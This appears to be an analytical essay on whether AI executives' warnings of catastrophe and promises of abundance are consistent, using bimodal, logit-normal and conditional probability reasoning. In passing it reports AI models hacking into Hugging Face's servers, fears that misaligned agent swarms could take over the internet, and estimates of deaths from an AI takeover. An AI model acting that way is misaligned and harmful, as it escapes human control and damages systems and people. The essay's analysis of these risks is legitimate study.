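# Bimodal outcome distributions and the reconciliation of AI doom warnings with promises of abundance

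## The warnings, the promises and the proposed reconciliation

Several of the people who run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies warn that the technology they build could kill everyone or take the future out of human hands, and some have put the chance of disaster as high as 20% or 25%. They also predict that it could cure most major diseases, speed up economic growth and give people almost anything they could want. One defence of their consistency is that the possible outcomes of advanced AI cluster at these two extremes, so someone could make both predictions in good faith. Statisticians would call such a forecast bimodal, because it has two separate peaks with less probability between them.

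The warnings and promises discussed here come mainly from five men. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, now develops the rival Grok models. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google.

### Terms

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The industry usually calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the Associated Press described as "a loosely defined term" in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running* (2026). A World Economic Forum council uses a narrower definition that covers only tasks in digital settings. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people.

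Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence without better alignment methods, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

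The term p(doom) refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, usually human extinction or permanent loss of human control, but definitions vary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI "destroys humanity". By September 2026 Axios was using doom as a "catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", from people who use AI to design biological weapons to systems that slip out of control. A forecaster who counts both extinction and permanent loss of control will therefore give a higher number than one who counts only extinction, even if they expect the same future.

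Abundance is the promised good outcome, with cured diseases, very fast growth and material plenty for all. Speakers describe it somewhat differently. Musk talks mostly about goods and income, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also includes "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", so he would presumably not consider a rich but unfree society enough.

### The puzzle

Commentators often sort people in AI into camps. Fortune (2025) described "the doomers versus the optimists" and a debate over whether AI is a doomsday technology or "the gateway to a world of future abundance". AI company leaders don't fit this division well because they both warn of doom and promise abundance, sometimes in consecutive sentences.

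The mismatch reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios reported that many people then wanted to know why anyone was racing toward a technology that its own builders thought could destroy us. Some took the warnings for marketing. But the builders may sincerely believe both the warnings and the promises, and the two predictions may be compatible.

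### The record from 2023 to 2026

In an early example, Altman paired the promise of AI with a warning at a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Without giving a probability for either outcome, he called the good case "so unbelievably good that you sound like a crazy person talking about it" and said the worst case "is lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*).

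Amodei did give a number that July, when an interviewer at a conference in Utah asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. "My guess is that things will go really well," he replied, but he saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". It is unclear what "go wrong" covered, because he had just sorted the dangers of AI into three tiers, according to *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023). The first tier was bias and misinformation, the second was misuse of models for science and engineering, and existential risk appeared only at the "extreme end" of the third.

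According to *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, called it far more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2018, and in March 2025 still gave a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity.

In June 2025, Pichai told the AI researcher Lex Fridman on his podcast that he was hopeful about p(doom), even though he considered the risk itself "actually pretty high". Axios reported that he was optimistic because he thought the higher the risk rose, the more likely humanity would be to rally and prevent the catastrophe. On this view, the risk is larger before people respond than after, though Pichai did not put a number on either.

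The next month, after the release of the model Grok 4, Musk said of AI that "most likely it'll be good". He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

The two-outcome reading rests mostly on a statement Amodei made on 17 September 2025. At a summit in Washington, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he saw "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* has the same wording for both.

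An aggregator site also attributes to Amodei the remark that there is "not much space" between the two outcomes. This would settle what he thought about outcomes in between, but unlike the percentages, which are well attested, the remark is unconfirmed. It doesn't appear in the report by Axios, which hosted the conversation, or in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance that AI could threaten job*, which is based on the video of the interview.

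Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory", and he saw risks in AI systems that improve themselves without a person in the loop. He also said that the next chapter was "for us to write, as humanity". The only percentage he discussed there was about timing, a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. In the World Economic Forum recording, Amodei predicted cures for cancer and perhaps the end of some tropical diseases. He also described "immense and grave risks" that people could address if they worked together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

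By the summer of 2026 Musk had become much more hopeful. He told *The Economist* in July that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that, short of a catastrophe such as global nuclear war, the world would then enter an "age of amazing abundance" (quoted in SmokingJoe's forum summary of the video, *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He thought unprecedented plenty for everyone was the most likely result. The interviewer asked whether he stood by his 10% to 20% estimate, and whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding. Musk said he would, but that if nobody could stop AI, all that remained was to make the bad outcome less likely. According to the headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026), Musk accepted a 20% chance of annihilation. That is stronger than the exchange IT之家 reported, in which the interviewer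 supplied the figure and Musk's "yes" was about the rocket. Hassabis published a post on AI regulation in the same month, after a conversation with Musk.

In September, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him a figure of 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). Later that month, Musk told China Media Group that the favourable scenario was about 90% likely and the negative one about 10%, according to *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) on the Russian news site Life.ru.

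Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* came out in the same weeks. He wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and could "create a world of abundance and empowerment", and he called for companies to slow down. His main evidence was the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with a similar degree of misalignment might take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably to his proposal.

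The latest statements were published within two days of each other. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credited AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and they thought that even a perfectly aligned system might escape control if it were too far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In a separate post, Altman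 wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and that "the right choices" can make it "very small". He rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it.

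Musk told the magazine *Tablet* on 1 December that civilisation is at its highest point so far and still climbing fast. But he also said the chance that a superintelligence runs out of control and destroys all or nearly all of humanity is not zero. The Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reported his remarks in *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

| Speaker and date | Bad case | Good case | Numbers in the remarks | Denied a middle? | Source |
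|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2023 | "lights-out for all of us" | "so unbelievably good" | – | No | Bove |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "this will go wrong" | "things will go really well" | 10% or 20% bad | No | Oreskovic |
| Pichai, June 2025 | "underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" | – | No | Axios |
| Musk, July 2025 | "even if it wasn't going to be good" | "Most likely it'll be good" | Up to 20% bad, from earlier remarks | No | Axios |
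| Amodei, September 2025 | "really, really badly" | "really, really well" | 25% bad, 75% good | By implication: the figures add up to 100% ("not much space" is unconfirmed) | Axios |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | "uncharted territory" | "for us to write, as humanity" | – | No | World Economic Forum |
| Musk, September 2026 | A negative scenario | A favourable scenario | 10% bad, 90% good | No | Life.ru |
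| Amodei, November 2026 | "great ill" | "great good" | Risks "very small" with the right choices | No | Amodei |
| Altman, November 2026 | Loss of human control | "maximize human empowerment" | – | No | OpenAI |
| Musk, December 2026 | Superintelligence destroys all or nearly all people | Civilisation at its peak and rising | Bad case "not zero" | No | 观察者网 |

Of the two men who gave numbers, Amodei raised his and Musk lowered his, but it is unclear how much either man's view changed. Amodei's 10% or 20% was for things going "wrong", which could include fairly ordinary failures, whereas his 25% answered a question about the destruction of humanity. If he meant both phrases literally, his pessimism grew by more than the figures suggest. But he may have been answering a different question in a different mood, and Axios noted that he had given 25% before. He has since turned against the idea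 of a fixed probability altogether, so his earlier figures are hard to apply to his current view. Musk's 10% is the bottom of his old range, and "not zero" fits any figure within it.

In 2023 Altman described the bad case as lights going out for everyone, but in 2026 he was concerned that people might survive and lose control of their future. Hassabis and Pichai offered no odds to compare, but both believe the result depends on how people respond.

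### Two extremes and the space between them

In most of their statements, the leaders say that AI could turn out very well or very badly, but not how likely a middle outcome is. A middle outcome here is a long-run result that is neither catastrophe nor near-utopia, such as uneven gains or a stable but unfree society. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that he may die or may recover completely has not said how likely a partial recovery is. Altman named a very good case and a very bad one in 2023, which is consistent both with a forecast that rules out middle outcomes and with one that puts most of the probability on them. The two-outcome defence needs the stronger claim that middle outcomes are unlikely.

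Amodei's statements differ in how much probability they leave for a middle outcome, since the probabilities of a bad, a middle and a good outcome must add up to 100%. In July 2023 he put the bad outcome at 10% or 20% and guessed that things would go really well. If that guess means a probability above 50%, the middle outcome could have had up to almost 40%. In September 2025 he gave the bad outcome 25% and the very good one 75%, leaving nothing for a middle outcome. The sourced numbers therefore support the two-outcome reading of Amodei even without the doubtful phrase "not much space". That support is fragile, though, because he was improvising on stage in reply to a question he disliked, and people who split a forecast into round quarters have rarely set aside a share for cases they were not asked about.

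Windows Central interpreted him differently, taking the 75% to be the chance that AI does not doom us. That is a much weaker claim than a 75% chance of things going very well, because it also covers a world where life improves only slightly and poverty persists.

Musk's 90% and 10% also add up to 100%, but they would come to about that whatever the shape of his forecast, because "favourable" and "negative" cover nearly every possible outcome. Even a modestly better world counts as favourable. The sum is more informative in Amodei's case because "really, really well" and "really, really badly" both describe extremes.

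Amodei has described what look like middle outcomes. In the same conversation with VandeHei, Windows Central reported, he warned that AI could push unemployment into double digits while creating "an unprecedented amount of wealth", and he suggested taxing AI companies to support people through the change. The takeover of the internet he fears would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but humanity would survive it. Both are events on the way to a long-run outcome, and someone who thinks only two such outcomes are possible can still expect mixed results before then. But the examples show that he uses "bad" for a wide range of events.

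In an interview excerpted in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, Amodei wondered whether the distance between the good ending and "some of the subtle bad endings" might be "relatively small", and compared it to eating or not eating a particular fruit in a garden. He may have meant that a small difference in what people do could lead to endings far apart in value. That would fit the two-outcome view well, since a tiny push would decide between the peaks. Or he may have meant that the endings themselves are close together, so that a future could be nearly right and still count as bad. In that case, some outcomes would lie between the two peaks.

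The leaders also disagree about which outcomes count as good. In the *Economist* interview, Musk thought it unlikely that people would still control AI in ten years, but he still expected plenty for all. Altman and Brockman want to avoid a world in which people no longer control their own future, even if that means never building superintelligence. A rich world run by machines is therefore close to the good outcome Musk expects and also close to OpenAI's bad one. It also counts as doom under the common definition of p(doom) that includes permanent loss of human control. Whether the middle of the distribution is empty depends partly on how such a world is classified, which no probability estimate can settle.

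Hassabis's phrase "uncharted territory" fits the two-outcome view least well. Someone who does not know what comes next might spread belief evenly over many outcomes, which would produce a distribution with no peaks rather than two.

### The reconciliation as an argument

The defence of the leaders mixes four questions: whether their beliefs are consistent, sincere and true, and whether they justify what the companies do. The beliefs could be consistent but false, and even a true belief about the odds might not be a good reason to build the technology. The full argument is as follows.

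1. The warning and the promise describe different possible futures. No leader predicts that AI will exterminate humanity and enrich it as well.
2. A person can give a substantial probability to catastrophe and a larger one to abundance, so long as the two do not exceed 100% together.
3. Middle outcomes have little probability, so the forecast is bimodal.
4. Something about advanced AI drives the future toward one extreme or the other. The usual candidate is alignment, which may succeed or fail.
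5. The leaders' warnings and promises report what they actually believe, and premises 1 to 4 describe that belief.
6. Careful developers can move probability from catastrophe to abundance, and this is reason enough for them to build advanced AI despite the remaining risk.

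## What a bimodal distribution is, and what consistency requires

In premise 3, the leaders' forecast counts as bimodal because it gives middle outcomes little probability. In statistics, however, a distribution is bimodal if its curve has two peaks, even if most of the probability lies between them.

### Density, mode and mean

Suppose a forecaster scores every possible long-run outcome of advanced AI from 0, the worst, to 100, the best. Her outcome distribution spreads 100% of probability over that scale. It can be drawn as a curve called a probability density, where the area under the curve between any two scores is the probability of an outcome between them. The curve's height measures how tightly probability is packed around a score, not the probability of that score. If 10% is spread evenly over five points, the curve is ten times as high there as it would be if the same 10% were spread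 evenly over 50.

A mode is a peak in the density, a score where the curve is higher than it is just to either side. A bimodal distribution has two modes, which can differ in height and can sit at the ends of the scale, as in a U-shaped curve.

The mean is the average of all the scores, weighted by probability. When a distribution has one symmetrical peak, the mean is at the peak and describes a typical result, but when there are two peaks, the mean can fall in the gap between them. If a forecaster expects a score near 0 or near 100, with equal odds, her forecast has a mean of about 50, even though she thinks a score of 50 is very unlikely.

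A similar pattern appears in Levin's forecast of how many people a superintelligence might kill, published in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts. He gave a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant alive in "zoo-like conditions", and an 8% chance of anything in between. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, although a death toll of 89% is in the range he thinks unlikely. The average works out to 89% if nearly everyone dies in 29 of every 37 takeovers and about half of humanity dies in the other eight.

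### Two causes can make one peak

The usual reason for expecting two peaks is premise 4, that alignment may succeed or fail. Each possibility has its own curve, and the full forecast is a mixture of the two, weighted by their probabilities. A mixture of two curves with different peaks often has only one peak.

Several statistics textbooks wrongly state that the heights of men and women, plotted together, form a bimodal distribution. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, checked this against survey data on Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, a gap of 5.2 inches. Two peaks would need a gap of about 6.1 inches, so the combined curve has a single broad hump.

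The rule is simplest for an equal mixture of two normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. If the means are μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviation is σ, the mixture has two peaks if and only if

|μ₂ − μ₁| > 2σ

Schilling and colleagues give a short proof. A normal curve bends downward, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean, and upward, like a bowl, further out. Halfway between the two means, the slopes of the two curves cancel, so the mixture is level there and has either a peak or a dip. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the halfway point is more than one standard deviation from each of them. Both curves bend upward there, so the mixture has a dip with a peak on either side. If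 the means are closer, both curves bend downward at the halfway point, which is the only peak. The mixture also has only one peak when the means are exactly two standard deviations apart.

Suppose failed alignment leads to scores around 40 and successful alignment to scores around 55, with equal odds and a standard deviation of 10 in each case. The gap of 15 is less than two standard deviations, so the forecast has one peak, between 47 and 48, even though the forecaster believes that alignment makes a real difference. If the averages are instead 20 and 80, the gap is six standard deviations, and the curve at 50 is only about 2% as high as at the peaks. Premise 4 therefore doesn't establish premise 3 by itself, because the two possibilities also have to be far apart compared with the uncertainty within each.

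Unequal odds require a wider gap between the means. With equal spreads, a 30–70 mixture needs means about 2.7 standard deviations apart, and a 25–75 split like Amodei's needs a little over 2.8. Even then, the second peak may be faint. In an equal mixture, the low point between the peaks is 36% below their height only once the means are about three standard deviations apart.

### Consistency without two peaks

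Probabilities for outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility are consistent if none is negative and they add up to 100%, no matter how many peaks the distribution has.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance to a very bad outcome, 25% to a very good one and 60% to something in between. She can sincerely warn people, since 15% is close to the odds of dying in a round of Russian roulette. She can also sincerely promise that AI could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, because she gives that a 25% chance. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 100, with "very bad" covering 0 to 25 and "very good" covering 75 to 100, her probability per point is 0.6% at the bottom, 1.2% in the middle and 1% at the top. Her warning and her promise are therefore consistent even though her distribution has only one peak, in the middle.

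However, she can say only that abundance is possible. To say that it is the most likely result, as Musk has, she would need a forecast of something like 15% very bad, 30% in between and 55% very good. On the same scale, her curve would be level through the bottom and middle and then rise at the top. So someone who expects abundance and fears catastrophe can have a forecast with one peak.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Canadian parliamentarians that some AI scenarios are "incredibly, fantastically good" and others "terrible". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he added that people talk about "human extinction and many things in between". These descriptions don't contradict each other, since they refer to different scenarios. He gave no probabilities in that answer, so we can't tell from it whether his forecast is bimodal.

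A forecast can also have two peaks and a likely middle. Suppose the first forecaster keeps her 15%, 60% and 25% but reserves "very bad" for the bottom ten points of the scale and "very good" for the top ten. Her probability per point is now 1.5% at the bottom, 0.75% in the middle and 2.5% at the top. The forecast is bimodal, but she still thinks a middle outcome is more likely than both extremes together. Two peaks are therefore not enough for the two-outcome defence. A small share for the middle isn't enough either unless the middle is fairly defined, because a narrow definition shrinks that share.

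### What two peaks add

A forecaster who gives middle outcomes only a 5% chance can reasonably talk about the extremes alone, since she leaves out very little. If she gives them 60%, she can still talk only about catastrophe and abundance without saying anything false, but her listeners won't learn what she thinks will probably happen. A bimodal forecast that gives middle outcomes little probability would therefore help defend the leaders against a charge of misleading people by omission, though they don't need one to answer a charge of contradiction.

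An empty middle also makes p(doom) far more informative, because all the remaining probability is on wonderful outcomes. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an undated online essay, attributes this picture to the rationalists, a community that has discussed AI risk for many years. In its deliberately simplified version of their story, a very powerful AI arrives fairly soon. Everyone dies if its makers have not solved alignment, and something close to utopia follows if they have. The resulting forecast has peaks near 0% and near 100% of the future's possible value, and p(doom) and the time until the AI arrives almost fully describe it.

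The essay's author expects something more like the present, "a compromise between many different stakeholders". Weaker AI systems would change the world gradually and probably make it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities would stay uneven, so a system that is superhuman at mathematics might not be superhuman at anything else. People could also trade with AI systems more easily than many assume. The author thinks alignment may well be fairly easy, which lowers the bad peak. The author also thinks humanity is unlikely to pursue the most ambitious ethical goals, which lowers the good one. The essay presents its two curves as rough sketches, so they illustrate a coherent alternative but don't show that it is right. If someone with such a forecast gave a p(doom) of 10%, readers could infer almost nothing from it about what that person expects in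 the other 90% of cases.

### How the scale can create the peaks

The number of peaks also depends on how a forecaster measures outcomes. Let x be the quality of the outcome on a scale with no ends, and suppose that her forecast of x is a normal curve with mean 0 and variance s², where s is the standard deviation. However large s² is, this forecast has one peak, at x = 0. Now convert quality into value, v, on a scale from 0 to 1:

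v = 1/(1 + e^−x)

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A quality of 0 gives a value of 0.5, a quality of 4 gives 0.98, and a quality of 6 gives 0.998. It suits the idea that once humanity has lost or gained nearly everything worth having, further changes in quality make little difference to value.

People who write about AI risk already use a curve of this shape. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid catastrophe with a lot of luck, argues that we "aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every improvement helps. Both curves flatten at the extremes, though that one maps the state of the world to a chance of success and the one here maps quality to value.

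Statisticians call the resulting distribution of v logit-normal. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, give its density, which for a mean of 0 is

f(v) = [1 / (s√(2π) · v(1 − v))] · exp(−[ln(v/(1 − v))]² / (2s²))

The exponential part of this formula is largest at v = 0.5, so it raises the density in the middle. The factor 1/(v(1 − v)) is smallest there and raises the density toward the ends, where the logistic function compresses long ranges of x into short ranges of v. When the forecast of x is wide enough, the second effect outweighs the first, and the distribution has two peaks, one on either side of v = 0.5.

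To find out how wide it has to be, take the logarithm of the density and look for the points where it is level. In terms of x, they are the solutions of

tanh(x/2) = x/s²

The left side equals 2v − 1, an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with a slope of 1/2 and then flattens. The right side is a straight line through zero with a slope of 1/s², so the two always meet at x = 0. If s² is at most 2, the line is at least as steep as the curve there, so they never meet again, and the distribution of value has a single peak at 0.5. If s² is more than 2, the line is shallower and crosses the curve once more on each side. The distribution then has a peak at each of those two crossings and a dip in the middle.

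| Variance of x (s²) | Peaks in quality, x | Peaks in value, v | Probability that v is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, at 0 | One, at 0.5 | 97% |
| 2 | One, at 0 | One, at 0.5 | 88% |
| 4 | One, at 0 | Two, near 0.02 and 0.98 | 73% |
| 25 | One, at 0 | Two, extremely close to 0 and 1 | 34% |

Within each row, the forecaster has the same beliefs about the future whether she reports x or v. With a variance of 4, her value curve peaks near the worst and best possible outcomes, but she still gives a 73% chance to the broad range between 0.1 and 0.9. With a variance of 25, she is so unsure about quality that most of the probability falls near the extremes of value. Great uncertainty and a scale that flattens at both ends are enough to produce this result, even if she believes in no mechanism that forces the future to one side or the other.

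This effect has caused problems in ecology. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* (Northrup and Gerber, 2018) examines how researchers estimate the probability that a species occupies a site. Many start from a wide normal distribution on the unbounded scale, hoping to assume as little as possible. Converted to probabilities, this distribution becomes "strongly bimodal", with peaks near 0 and 1. In simulations where the species occupied 90% of sites, very wide starting distributions produced estimates with a false second peak near 100%. In real data on gray jays in Oregon, choosing a wider starting distribution could alone change a researcher's conclusion about whether mature forest affects the birds.

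Other features of a forecast survive a change of scale, provided the new scale keeps outcomes in the same order. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) states this principle for quantiles, the points below which a given share of the probability lies. If half of the forecast lies below a quality of 0, half also lies below a value of 0.5. The probability of a named event, such as permanent loss of human control, doesn't change either. But stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others can give a smooth forecast one peak, two peaks or none.

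Extinction is a partial exception. On a scale that counts survivors, every form of extinction scores zero. If a forecaster gives extinction a 10% probability, stretching the scale cannot spread that 10% out, so the spike at zero is real. Abundance has no such single point, because people can always be a little richer or healthier.

### Naming the axis

The claim that AI outcomes are bimodal means little unless the speaker says which outcome is being measured, such as survival, income, wellbeing or total value. The same person's forecast can have two peaks on one of these measures and one peak on another.

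Levin's forecast of survival has two clear peaks. He was responding to Ryan Greenblatt, who argued in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AI systems take over, they will kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. That view leaves much more room for partial death tolls than Levin's forecast does. Greenblatt doubted that moderate disagreements on this point should change what people do, and Levin agreed. Levin's upper peak means only that most people live. His 63% could include a world of abundance, a world much like today's and a dictatorship, so a two-peaked forecast of survival isn't evidence for the promise of abundance.

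Income has a floor but no obvious ceiling, so an upper peak has no maximum to cluster around. Wellbeing may be distributed differently. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, a hundredfold increase adds less than seven times as much as a doubling. Two groups of outcomes far apart in dollars could therefore be close enough in wellbeing to form a single peak. Total value might also include future generations, freedom and perhaps the lives of AI systems, and the shape of its distribution depends partly on whether value has an upper limit.

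A single future can also rank differently depending on what the axis measures. If everyone survives and output grows a hundredfold, but a few owners keep nearly all the gains, that future ranks near the top for survival and average income. A typical person's wellbeing, however, could be close to what it is now.

The choice of axis matters because the leaders' warnings are mostly about survival and control, while their promises are mostly about health and wealth. The warnings and promises can be consistent without a common scale. But to put them at two ends of one distribution, someone must decide how much a loss of control counts against a cure for cancer.

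### One forecaster or two camps

People also use "bimodal" to describe a population split between optimists and pessimists. That is a distribution of people's answers, as in a poll of p(doom), rather than one person's distribution over possible futures.

An individual's forecast can have two peaks when the spread of opinion across a group has only one, and vice versa. Suppose everyone in a group thinks that catastrophe and near-utopia are equally likely and that nothing else can happen. Each person's forecast has two peaks, but a poll of their p(doom) would have one, at 50%. Now suppose that half the group expects scores around 20, the other half expects scores around 80, and each person's forecast has a single narrow peak. The average of their forecasts has two peaks. A split like this would explain why one expert warns of doom while another promises abundance, but not why the same chief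 executive does both.

A dispute on an online forum shows how hard it can be to interpret even the shape of a distribution of answers across a population. One member shared a poll about AI and extinction in which answers clustered at the low and high ends. He argued that if people disagreed only about the details, their answers should follow a normal distribution, so the two peaks suggested that they estimated p(doom) by fundamentally different methods. He listed several routes to extinction that people might have in mind, from sudden self-improvement to an arms race.

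A commenter replied that the poll's answer ranges had produced the peaks. He argued that the natural scale for comparing probabilities is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no endpoints. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, so going from 1% to 0.1% is about as large a move as going from 10% to 1%. The poll's two middle options covered limited ranges of log-odds, but the two outer options were unbounded, so they would collect many answers if opinions varied widely. He found the results consistent with a single normal distribution in log-odds, with a mean of about −2.5 (a p(doom) of roughly 8%) and a standard deviation of about 5, and saw "no evidence for bimodality".

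His fit implies that about a third of people would answer below 1% and about 8% would answer above 99%, even without two separate camps. The mathematical effect is the same as in the value example, because log-odds is the inverse of the logistic function. A standard deviation of 5 means a variance of 25, well above the level needed to produce two peaks on the probability scale.

Even in this single-peaked distribution, people disagree widely. Someone one standard deviation below the mean has a p(doom) of about 0.06%, and someone one standard deviation above it has a p(doom) of about 92%, so the first member was right that the disagreement was more than a matter of details. And because the poll had only four answer ranges, many distributions would fit it, including some with two peaks, so the commenter showed only that the poll was weak evidence for two peaks.

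Small samples and rounding also cause false peaks. Schilling and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which E. A. Murphy drew twelve histograms, each from 50 random values of a single normal distribution. About eight looked irregular enough to call bimodal. In another example, 77 male students at the University of California, Davis, reported their own heights, and the chart had a spike at exactly six feet, probably because slightly shorter men had rounded up. A poll of p(doom) is likely to have similar spikes at 10% and 50%, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

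## Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A rival account reconciles the warnings with the promises by treating both as conditional forecasts, which hold only if some stated thing happens. A leader who promises abundance is describing what follows if everything goes right, and when he warns of disaster, he is describing what follows if, for example, nobody takes further precautions. Because the two forecasts start from different assumptions, both can be true even if a middle outcome is the most likely, so this account does not need premise 3.

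### From conditional to unconditional

An unconditional forecast averages over all such conditions according to how likely they are. The rule for doing this is the law of total probability. For any outcome A and condition B,

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true.

Suppose a forecaster thinks abundance is 90% likely if alignment succeeds and impossible if it fails, and she gives alignment a 75% chance. Her unconditional probability of abundance is

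0.90 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.675

or 67.5%. If she tells an audience that abundance is 90% likely and leaves out the condition, they will think she is a good deal more hopeful than she is.

Suppose she also thinks catastrophe is 40% likely without strong action to prevent it and 10% likely with it, and that strong action is a coin toss. Her p(doom) is

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

or 25%, although she doesn't expect a 25% risk in either case. If strong action became 80% likely, her p(doom) would fall to 16% without her having learned anything new about the technology.

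A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in AI forecasts, gave a starker example with two coins. The first coin is fair. The second has a 99% chance of heads if the first lands heads, and a 1% chance if it lands tails. Before the first flip, the second coin has a 50% chance of heads, far from its chance after that flip. The commenter argued that forecasters should take the ordinary average across possible worlds, as the law of total probability does. The geometric mean, which some prefer, would give 9.9%, and bets at those odds would not be fair.

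The forecaster's two calculations are consistent if alignment failure and catastrophe are the same event, since each has a probability of 25%. A further assumption is that aligned AI brings abundance 90% of the time, whether or not anyone takes strong action.

| Outcome | Without strong action | With strong action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Middle outcome | 6% | 9% | 7.5% |
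| Abundance | 54% | 81% | 67.5% |

She could tell one audience that abundance is 90% likely if alignment succeeds, and another that catastrophe is 40% likely if nobody acts. These figures add up to 130%, which would be impossible if they were unconditional forecasts of mutually exclusive outcomes, but both come from one consistent forecast. The middle outcome doesn't have to be unlikely, either. If she thought aligned AI had a 40% chance of bringing abundance, a middle outcome would be the most likely, at 45%.

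This reconciliation is too easy, because a sympathetic listener can make almost any two forecasts compatible by adding the missing conditions. It is a good defence of a speaker only if he stated those conditions or made them obvious from the context.

### What a quoted p(doom) can hide

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) called the term "p(doom)" "actively harmful" because people use it for different quantities. His examples include the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after AGI arrives, assuming it does.

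Some forecasts are conditional on someone building advanced AI, while others include the chance that nobody does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster who accepts that figure and expects a 25% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives this century could quote either 25% or an overall risk of 20%.

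The date matters too. If the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the median expert expects it to do so by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute left out the "if" in its heading for this result. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%. Amodei attached no date to his 25%, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covered only extinction within a single decade, so Hubinger could be the more pessimistic of the two.

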